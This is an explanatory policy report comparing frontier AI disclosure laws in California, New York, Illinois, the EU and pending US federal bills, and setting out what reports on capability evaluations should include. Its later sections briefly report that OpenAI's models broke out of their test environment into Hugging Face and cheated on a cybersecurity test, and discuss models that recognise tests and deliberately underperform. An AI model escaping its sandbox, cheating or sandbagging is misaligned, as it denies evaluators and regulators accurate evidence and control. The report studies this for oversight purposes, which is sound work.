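# What mandatory disclosure requirements for frontier AI developers should contain

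## What frontier developers publish and what the law now asks of them

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mandatory disclosure requirements require these companies to tell the public or a regulator how they test their models for dangerous abilities and manage the risks they find. Companies first published this information voluntarily. Disclosure became mandatory in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

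The three state laws share their main definitions almost word for word. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties discussed here apply to companies of that size. They must assess "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

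An incident counts under the state duties only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Much of what developers report about their models, such as biased answers, therefore falls outside those duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, the European list also covers weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation.

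### The documents

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and the evaluations discussed here look for abilities that could cause severe harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI described that test in GPT-4's system card. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model release, covering tests, safeguards and known limits. A "model card" is usually shorter, though companies use the two names loosely.

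A safety framework is a standing document that covers all of a company's models, whereas a system card covers one release. In the framework, the company explains which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it looks for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an early example. Such a document is called a "frontier AI framework" in California and a "Safety and Security Framework" in Europe.

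Some companies also keep a transparency hub, a web page that gathers or links to safety information. Anthropic runs one under that name. Because a company can change its hub at any time without issuing a new document, the hub is convenient for readers but hard to use as evidence of what the company had disclosed on a given day.

The transparency report is a creation of the state laws. Every frontier developer must publish one before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are modest:

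- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large frontier developer's transparency report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can comply by putting this information in a system card rather than a separate publication, so the card that Anthropic issued with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could double as that model's transparency report.

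The nearest European equivalent is the Model Report, which goes to the regulator, while the public gets at most a summary. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the report to the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, before they release a model with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the report's contents: how the company identified and analysed risks, what it did to reduce them, how the model behaves and what external evaluators did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, so they have to send the Office these reports.

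Some of the official names are misleading. The "disclosure statement" that New York and Illinois require is a registration form listing company names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The EU Code's "Transparency" chapter covers technical documentation, such as architecture, training data and energy use, while its chapter on safety and security covers severe risk.

### How a voluntary practice became a duty

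California's first attempt went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also turned to outside experts for an alternative, and a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

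The approach in that report is known as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind it in *Trust but Verify*. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the government trusts them to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check what they claim. Disclosure lets outsiders hold a company to its word now and gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. Cuéllar co-wrote the paper, so this is partly the approach as its designers see it. The paper concedes that the checking side is unfinished, because California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

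California put this approach into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Each large developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. It must then publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten listed topics, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased models. Kodama and Chen note that a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, a developer that abandoned a published safety commitment risked little more than embarrassment. In California, it must now keep the commitment until it changes the framework, and it must publish any material change with a justification.

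In the bill's findings, the legislature explained why it made reporting compulsory when the leading companies were already doing it. It accepted that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure the transparency and protection the public needs. It concluded that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

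The finding stops short of saying that voluntary reporting had failed. It is compatible with some companies having reported well, and California's findings name no company and cite no figures. The wording also combines two separate complaints, that reports contain too little detail and that they can't be compared because each company picks its own tests and describes them in its own way. Fixing one would not necessarily fix the other, since every company could publish the same few lines. SB 53 deals with the plainest failure, which is publishing nothing. It does less about the other two, since it requires "summaries" of assessments that each company conducts under its own framework, and it prescribes no format. Two developers could both comply with reports that no reader could compare, which is hard to reconcile with the word "standardized" in the finding.

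### The four regimes in December 2026

| Law | Status | Who receives the information | Documents required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Frontier AI framework; transparency report; summaries of risk assessments on internal use; critical safety incident reports |
| New York: RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
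| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and an independent audit report |
| EU: AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The European AI Office; the public, in summary and only where needed | Under the Code: Safety and Security Framework; Model Report; serious incident reports; technical documentation |

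The state laws require companies to publish the framework and the transparency report on their websites. Companies also send a state agency confidential incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it. Under the EU Code, signatories give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework, and they publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when that is needed to reduce risk. California law therefore gives outside researchers more information than European law does, but gives regulators less.

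New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to the California act in many respects, with a few important differences. The official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), sets the start date as 1 January 2027.

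The new office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, so the duties could become more specific without a new statute. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire only in September. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

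**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in early July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that he told reporters Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to. Most of the act follows California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies its annual independent audit requirement as the first in the United States. The act also requires large developers' risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

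Some duties under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start in 2027 and others in 2028, and law firms give both years as the start date. Under section 99, the act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, and section 18 repeats that date for the disclosure statement. Subsections 10(a) and 10(d) postpone the framework and the audit to 1 January 2028, or later for a company that has only just become a large developer and needs its first audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same years for these duties and places the whistleblower rules in 2027.

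Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws gives no Illinois date for the transparency report. Subsection 10(c), which contains the duty, has no date of its own, so the general date of 1 January 2027 should govern. The same goes for incident reports and the summaries on internal use. This seems a better reading than 2028, because the legislature wrote the later date into two subsections and left it out of the others. The argument for 2028 is that a large developer's transparency report has to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until then, but any large frontier developer that California law covers will already have one. A developer planning a release in 2027 should assume that Illinois will require a transparency report.

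**European Union.** The AI Act is binding law, while the Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with it. Meta declined to sign the code. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the act's safety requirements, and that it can expect more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. The act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

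For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to correct a failing, restrict a model's access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

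The AI Office's resources are small relative to its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. A few days before that, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Benifei cited the break-in when he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

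## How tightly to word the duty

A legislature can list the facts it wants disclosed, tell developers to describe their own approach, leave the details to an agency, or refer to industry best practice. This choice determines who decides whether a developer has disclosed enough. Most statutes combine these methods, and California's SB 53 uses three of the four in one section.

The tightest wording is a closed list of required items. SB 53 requires every frontier developer's transparency report to include, among other items, "the release date of the frontier model", according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The legislature has already decided how much disclosure is enough, and anyone can check the report against the statute in a few minutes.

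The duty to publish a safety framework is much looser. It requires a document that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. The legislature chose the topics, but the developer decides how much to write about each, unless the attorney general persuades a court that an answer is too thin to count as a description. This has become the usual method in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three enacted laws.

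The clearest example of the agency method is a pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have a Commerce Department official issue "regulations establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The agency would take public comment before deciding what is enough, and it could later change the requirements without a new statute. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8094, would give a federal commission a year to set transparency requirements for foundation models, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others.

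When a law refers to best practice, the industry decides what that means, or a court does if there is a dispute. SB 53 encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices" but does not require them to. The Illinois General Assembly wrote a binding version for auditors, who must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier safety has nothing as settled as the written standards financial auditors have had for decades, so a developer under a similar duty could dispute what best practice is before anyone asked whether it had followed it.

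### One item in four wordings

The second topic on California's framework list is how a developer defines and assesses its thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The table uses each of the four forms to word the duty to describe how thresholds are assessed. The wordings and answers are invented, and each answer is about the least a developer could say to satisfy the wording.

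| Method | Possible wording | A minimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "State each threshold, the test you use for it, and the score that counts as crossing it." | "Help with biological weapons; a 200-question virology exam; 75%." |
| Own approach | "Describe how you assess thresholds." | "Our experts assess each model against our thresholds before release, using methods suited to its risks." |
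| Agency standard | "Assess thresholds by the methods in the agency's rules and report the results on its form." | The agency's form, with the shortest entry it accepts in every box |
| Best practice | "Describe how you assess thresholds, in the detail customary among leading developers." | A passage about as specific as the thinnest one from a major competitor |

The closed-list answer is short, but outsiders can criticize it. A virologist could say that the exam is too easy, or that a model scoring 70% is already dangerous. The developer would still have complied, because the list does not require the exam to be good.

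The second answer contains nothing that an outsider could show to be false. Another developer might write ten useful pages under the same wording, so what readers learn depends on each company's goodwill. An agency form would produce answers that readers can compare across companies. Of the four wordings, this comes closest to the "standardized" reporting that California's legislature said it wanted. But developers would have nothing to fill in until the agency wrote the form. Under the best-practice wording, the minimum would rise if the leading developers published more and fall if a few of them published less.

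### The incentive to be vague

A developer bound by its own framework has a reason to promise little. Suppose one large developer in California promises to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, both before release and every six months afterwards. Another promises to test "at appropriate intervals". If both go a year without testing, the first has broken the law, while the second can say it judged a year to be an appropriate interval. A cautious company lawyer would prefer the second framework, although the first is far more useful to the public.

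Heavier penalties give developers more reason to make vague promises, unless the law also sets how specific those promises must be. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, which would make a precise promise more expensive to break.

It is less clear how strong the incentive is in practice. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue under the California definition. A developer can also drop an unwanted promise by amending its framework, and customers and researchers may trust it somewhat less if the framework is evasive. To find out whether the law has made frameworks vaguer, someone would have to compare versions from before and after January 2026 and count the commitments specific enough to break.

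SB 53 does not specify how detailed a description must be. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins implementation, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects more broadly that no law in force or proposed when it wrote requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of the three state laws. A developer could comply by publishing and following a clear, detailed and honest framework that commits it to very little. More precise wording would let everyone see that the plan was poor, but it would not oblige the developer to adopt a better one.

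### Why not simply write a longer list?

The usual reply is that fixed lists go out of date and invite box-ticking. The recent history of these laws gives the first point good support. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defined catastrophic risk as threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus serious harm from models acting autonomously against the intent of their developers and users. That definition doesn't cover a criminal who uses an obedient model to break into computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, credits the model's "unprecedented cyber capabilities" with a remarkable shift in the policy debate. A statute built on Anthropic's definition would have missed the risk that mattered most to legislators a year later.

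California's definition is also out of date, though less so. It covers cyberattacks by a model itself, but its list of weapons that a model might help a person build omits cyber weapons. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act added "cyber weapon" to that list ten months after Governor Newsom signed the definition into law.

These examples concern lists of risks, however, and a list of questions should last longer. "Which test do you use, and what score counts as crossing the threshold?" will still be a sensible question when every current test is obsolete. Developers can still choose their methods, but they must describe them specifically. Obsolescence is therefore a strong argument against a statute that names particular tests, but a weak one against a statute that specifies what developers must disclose about their own tests.

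Box-ticking is the harder problem because a developer can answer every question on such a list and still rely on a poor evaluation. No wording will prevent this unless someone competent judges the answers, so most of the proposed compromises add a reviewer of some kind.

Anthropic's own proposal is the exception. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but the statute would set minimum contents, some of them very concrete, such as the name of the corporate officer responsible. The proposal would also give companies 30 days to cure a violation. That makes precise promises less risky and so weakens the incentive to be vague, but a company could ignore a commitment until somebody noticed, then fix the violation without penalty.

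The FRONTIER Act would add two outside checks on developers' frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. The very largest developers would then have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal licence, to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says each developer would pick its own verifier from those the Commerce Department has licensed, and the verifier would see the company's full operations and records.

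The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. That largely answers ARI's complaint, but two verifiers could apply the test to the same model and disagree, since there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Developers below the top tier would face only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, which they could pass easily if those frameworks were vague. For them, how strict the duty is would depend on how demanding the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were.

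Those requirements would come from an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists what the Under Secretary would have to produce, including licensing rules for verifiers and criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial". The bill creates the post in a single line among its definitions. The quality of an agency standard depends on the agency, so a drafter who relies on one should decide what applies if the agency misses its deadline.

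ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would give the government a larger role. Developers would publish frameworks that meet federal standards, and the government itself would examine the developers. Accredited private verifiers would also take part, and in the final phase the government would assign them, so developers couldn't pick a lenient one.

Ball (2025), then a researcher at the non-profit Fathom, proposed a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, so developers would have a reason to satisfy the certifier instead of promising as little as possible. But people harmed by such misuse would lose a route to compensation, and a developer that stayed out would have no obligations under the system.

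### The proposals for a federal rule

The FRONTIER Act is separate from the reporting bill that the House received in June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) identifies the June bill as Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, and GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477. The two bills are easy to confuse because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that same month. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of that larger framework.

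| | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Anthropic, 2025 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others, 23 July 2026 | Moran (R), 25 June 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Companies above thresholds that combine computing power, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending | Three tiers of developer, all above 10^26 operations | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates |
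| Main contents | Framework; system card; certificate of compliance | Framework; transparency report; audit report; incident reports; risk summaries on internal use | Reports on dangerous behaviour, capabilities and security breaches |
| Who receives them | The public | The public and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders |
| Effect on state duties | None stated | Overrides them | Leaves them in place |
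| Status | A company proposal | In House committee at the last recorded action | In House committee at the last recorded action |

Anthropic's two-page proposal would require a framework that identifies the models it covers, describes how the company plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, explains how the framework can be changed, names the responsible officer, and describes how employees can raise concerns. Each new model, or substantial new capability in an old one, would need a system card summarizing the tests, their results and the safeguards that the framework required. The company would also have to certify publicly that it had complied. SB 53 is similar in outline but requires neither a named officer nor a certification. Both would be easy to add, and they would make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody in particular was in charge.

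The FRONTIER Act combines all four drafting methods. Its transparency report is a closed list close to California's, its framework is a self-description on nine topics, the Under Secretary sets the minimum, and the first of the nine topics is how the developer takes account of widely accepted best practices. The bill calls for information on how the developer "carries out" each topic. That wording is worth copying over California's, which has developers describe how they "approach" each one, because a company can have an approach to something it has never done. But the bill requires only "information relating to" these matters, which is not worth copying because a single sentence could satisfy it on almost any topic.

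The bill also defines a "large" developer differently, as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. California's definition is based only on revenue, with a much higher threshold. A well-funded laboratory with relatively little revenue would therefore be exempt from California's framework duty but subject to the federal one. Developers in the top tier, who need a licensed verifier, have more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

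The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action as of September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of those bills sounds like the FRONTIER Act because it includes duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, but LegiScan showed no committee vote on the Act.

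The AI Incident Reporting Act would give a developer seven days to report incidents and certain capabilities, including a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety. The developer would also have to report near misses that did no harm only through luck. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) requires no published framework or transparency report, and it exempts what developers submit from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Governments could not use a report to regulate the developer that sent it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. The bill could give officials valuable information, but the public would learn almost nothing from it directly. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the bill's only sponsor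 and referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee as its latest step.

Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The idea is likely to persist even if the bills lapse. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

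### When a federal rule replaces state duties

A federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets.

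The word "new" is likely to cause disputes. California's duties were in force before the bill was introduced, so the state could argue that they are not new, whatever the sponsors' summary says. Naming the three statutes in the bill would settle the question. Section 9 also has no start date of its own and would presumably apply from enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. For much of that year, a large developer might have no enforceable duty to publish or follow a framework.

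Preemption was the most disputed part of the June draft, which would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The sponsors then narrowed the clause. The draft had a blanket rule on the regulation of AI development, while the FRONTIER Act's clause covers three specific functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. But the narrower clause has no expiry date, so preemption in those three areas would be permanent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts narrow preemption in principle, but only in exchange for a federal framework that meets minimum conditions.

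State legislatures have also prepared for a federal rule that leaves their own laws in force. They wrote equivalence clauses, under which complying with a federal standard counts as complying with the state duty, so that developers don't have to do the same work twice.

California's clause allows a federal standard to replace only the state's incident-reporting rules, not its requirements for the framework and the transparency report, which are in a different section. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard. If it falls short, it violates California law, so the state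 could penalize it even if the federal document is guidance with no penalties of its own.

Section 17 of Illinois's engrossed bill goes further, treating a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying "with this Act", which covers the framework, the transparency report and the audit as well as incident reports. In return, the federal standard must meet more conditions. Besides requiring equivalent incident reporting, it must aim to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least nearly as strict as the state's. The state agency must designate federal standards that qualify, whereas California's office may choose whether to do so.

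Moran's bill sets a seven-day deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's 15 days, so California could plausibly accept those reports in place of its own, but Illinois could not, because it has a 72-hour deadline and requires audits, which the bill does not. The FRONTIER Act, with a 72-hour deadline and annual audits, looks much closer to what Illinois requires. But if Congress passed it with section 9 intact, it would preempt the state duties, so the equivalence clause would hardly matter.

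None of the conditions in the Illinois clause mentions publication, so a federal rule that required confidential incident reports and confidential audits might qualify. A developer could then stop publishing its framework and transparency reports in Illinois. The agency could refuse to designate such a rule on the ground that it does not deal with risk in an equivalent way, but the text does not require that reading. Drafters elsewhere would be safer matching each duty separately, so that only a federal duty to publish can replace a state duty to publish.

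## What to require about capability evaluations

Drafters who want developers to answer specific questions about their tests have to choose those questions, and California's legislature chose very few in SB 53. According to AGORA's copy of the law, developers must summarize their risk assessments, the results and outside involvement, but they don't have to name a test, give a score, or explain what score would have worried them.

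### One result, written twice

Take an invented developer that tests whether its new model can solve problems in a virology laboratory. The model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, and the developer publishes this:

> We assessed the model for biological risk. It scored below our threshold. No third party took part.

That probably satisfies SB 53. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the score really is below the threshold, so the attorney general would have little to work with. A fuller version might read:

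> The test has 100 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Before testing, we set a threshold of 70, the average score of the specialists who took the test. The release version of the model, with its safeguards on, answered 62 correctly (95% confidence interval: about 52 to 72). It had one attempt at each question and no web search. It refused nine questions, which we marked as wrong. No third party took part.

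The confidence interval shows how much the chance selection of questions could have affected the score. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

The interval extends past 70, so the test can't rule out that the model is at the threshold. A model that would get 70% right on an endless supply of such questions would still score 62 or lower about one time in twenty. So the developer has some evidence that its model is below the threshold, but less than the short version suggests. If the model had answered the same share correctly on 150 questions, the interval would have ended just short of 70.

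The refusals may matter more. The model answered 91 questions and got 62 (68%) right. If the refused questions were about as hard as the others, someone who got past the safeguards would have a model that scores around 68%, before any gain from web search or a second attempt.

The longer version also helps the developer, because it shows that the company had a reason for its threshold and set it before seeing the score. An official who read it might accept the release or ask for a longer test with the safeguards off, while the short version would give the official no reason to ask for anything.

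### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The criteria fall under six headings: the threat, the test's construction and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, its performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results.

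The checklist is based on an earlier one by Luca Righetti, a co-author at the research organisation GovAI. The three lead authors each extended it separately, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people score two published model reports with a near-final version to find wording that people might interpret differently. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum standard and one point for meeting its fuller standard. The authors think a report that misses full marks on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny.

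STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test. This suits a disclosure law well, because an official can check whether the facts are there without first settling whether the test was any good. To make empty answers harder, STREAM replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developers made the test, with narrower ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

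### What the test stands for

A score on a virology quiz means little unless the developer explains which danger it relates to. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says such tests are meant to find out what "a particular actor" can accomplish with a model, or what the model can accomplish by itself. STREAM requires the developer to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would help. In STREAM's sample text, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and their main obstacle is laboratory technique. Questions about failed experiments are a sensible test for that threat but would be a poor one for a state weapons programme, which already employs people who can answer them.

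The developer should also explain what a high or low score would prove. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score may only mean that the developer needs a harder test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score only means that the test hasn't shown the model to be harmless.

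The date of the threshold matters because a developer that has already seen its model score 62 can then set the threshold for concern at 70. STREAM requires developers to state whether they set the threshold before or after the test. For full marks on a related criterion, they must also disclose whether they preregistered, publicly or with a credible outside body, what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion.

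Thresholds don't help much once a test is saturated, meaning that good models all score near its practical ceiling. OpenAI's report on o3 listed a score of 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, ran the version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress in OpenAI's report may have come from the format.

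The o3 case suggests that scores on old tests are still worth publishing. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, so outsiders could work out that the test might no longer distinguish between the two models.

### The model, its safeguards and the effort

Model names are too imprecise to identify which version a developer tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explained that ChatGPT users were getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on the July version. Both versions were called GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI distinguished them by month. A developer that tests an early version should estimate how much more capable the released version is, since training often continues after testing begins.

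Safeguards can badly distort a capability score. SecureBio compared a pre-release model with others on two tests of pathology and molecular biology. Two of the comparison models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so SecureBio corrected for refusals before ranking the models. Without that correction, the scores would have combined those models' lack of knowledge with their refusals. Readers need the score with safeguards on, which describes the product for ordinary users, as well as the score without them, which is closer to what a determined attacker might get.

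Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, more time, better instructions or extra training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Developers can report the settings they used in a line or two. In a joint exercise by government institutes, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers gave each model ten attempts at every cybersecurity task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and two standard programming tools. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test with a higher token limit.

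This level of disclosure is still uncommon in AI testing. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a database of published test results, found that 78% of the results omitted at least one relevant detail of the set-up, most often the maximum output length. Most of those results don't concern dangerous abilities, so the figure is better evidence about AI testing in general than about safety reports.

Settings matter even more for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. A single success rate can hide that a model broke rules to finish. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends separate figures for the tasks an agent attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and completed with independent verification. It also recommends reporting how often people had to intervene and how serious the failures were.

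**Models that recognise tests.** A model that detects a test might deliberately underperform, which would make a low score worthless. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice treats this as a form of deception and obliges signatories to use methods that reduce the risk. Models can also cheat to raise their scores. CSIS reports that, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, the company's models obtained information during the Hugging Face break-in that helped them cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking.

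A disclosure rule can require developers to report how they looked for signs that a model had recognized a test or cheated on it, how many transcripts they read, and what they found. Disclosure can't fix a test that the model recognized, but even a developer's admission that it did not check would be useful, because readers would know to put less weight on a reassuring score.

### Comparisons and small samples

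A score of 62 could be alarming or trivial, depending on how people do on the same questions. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They disclose that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which makes Gemini look better by comparison. Readers couldn't tell this from the scores alone.

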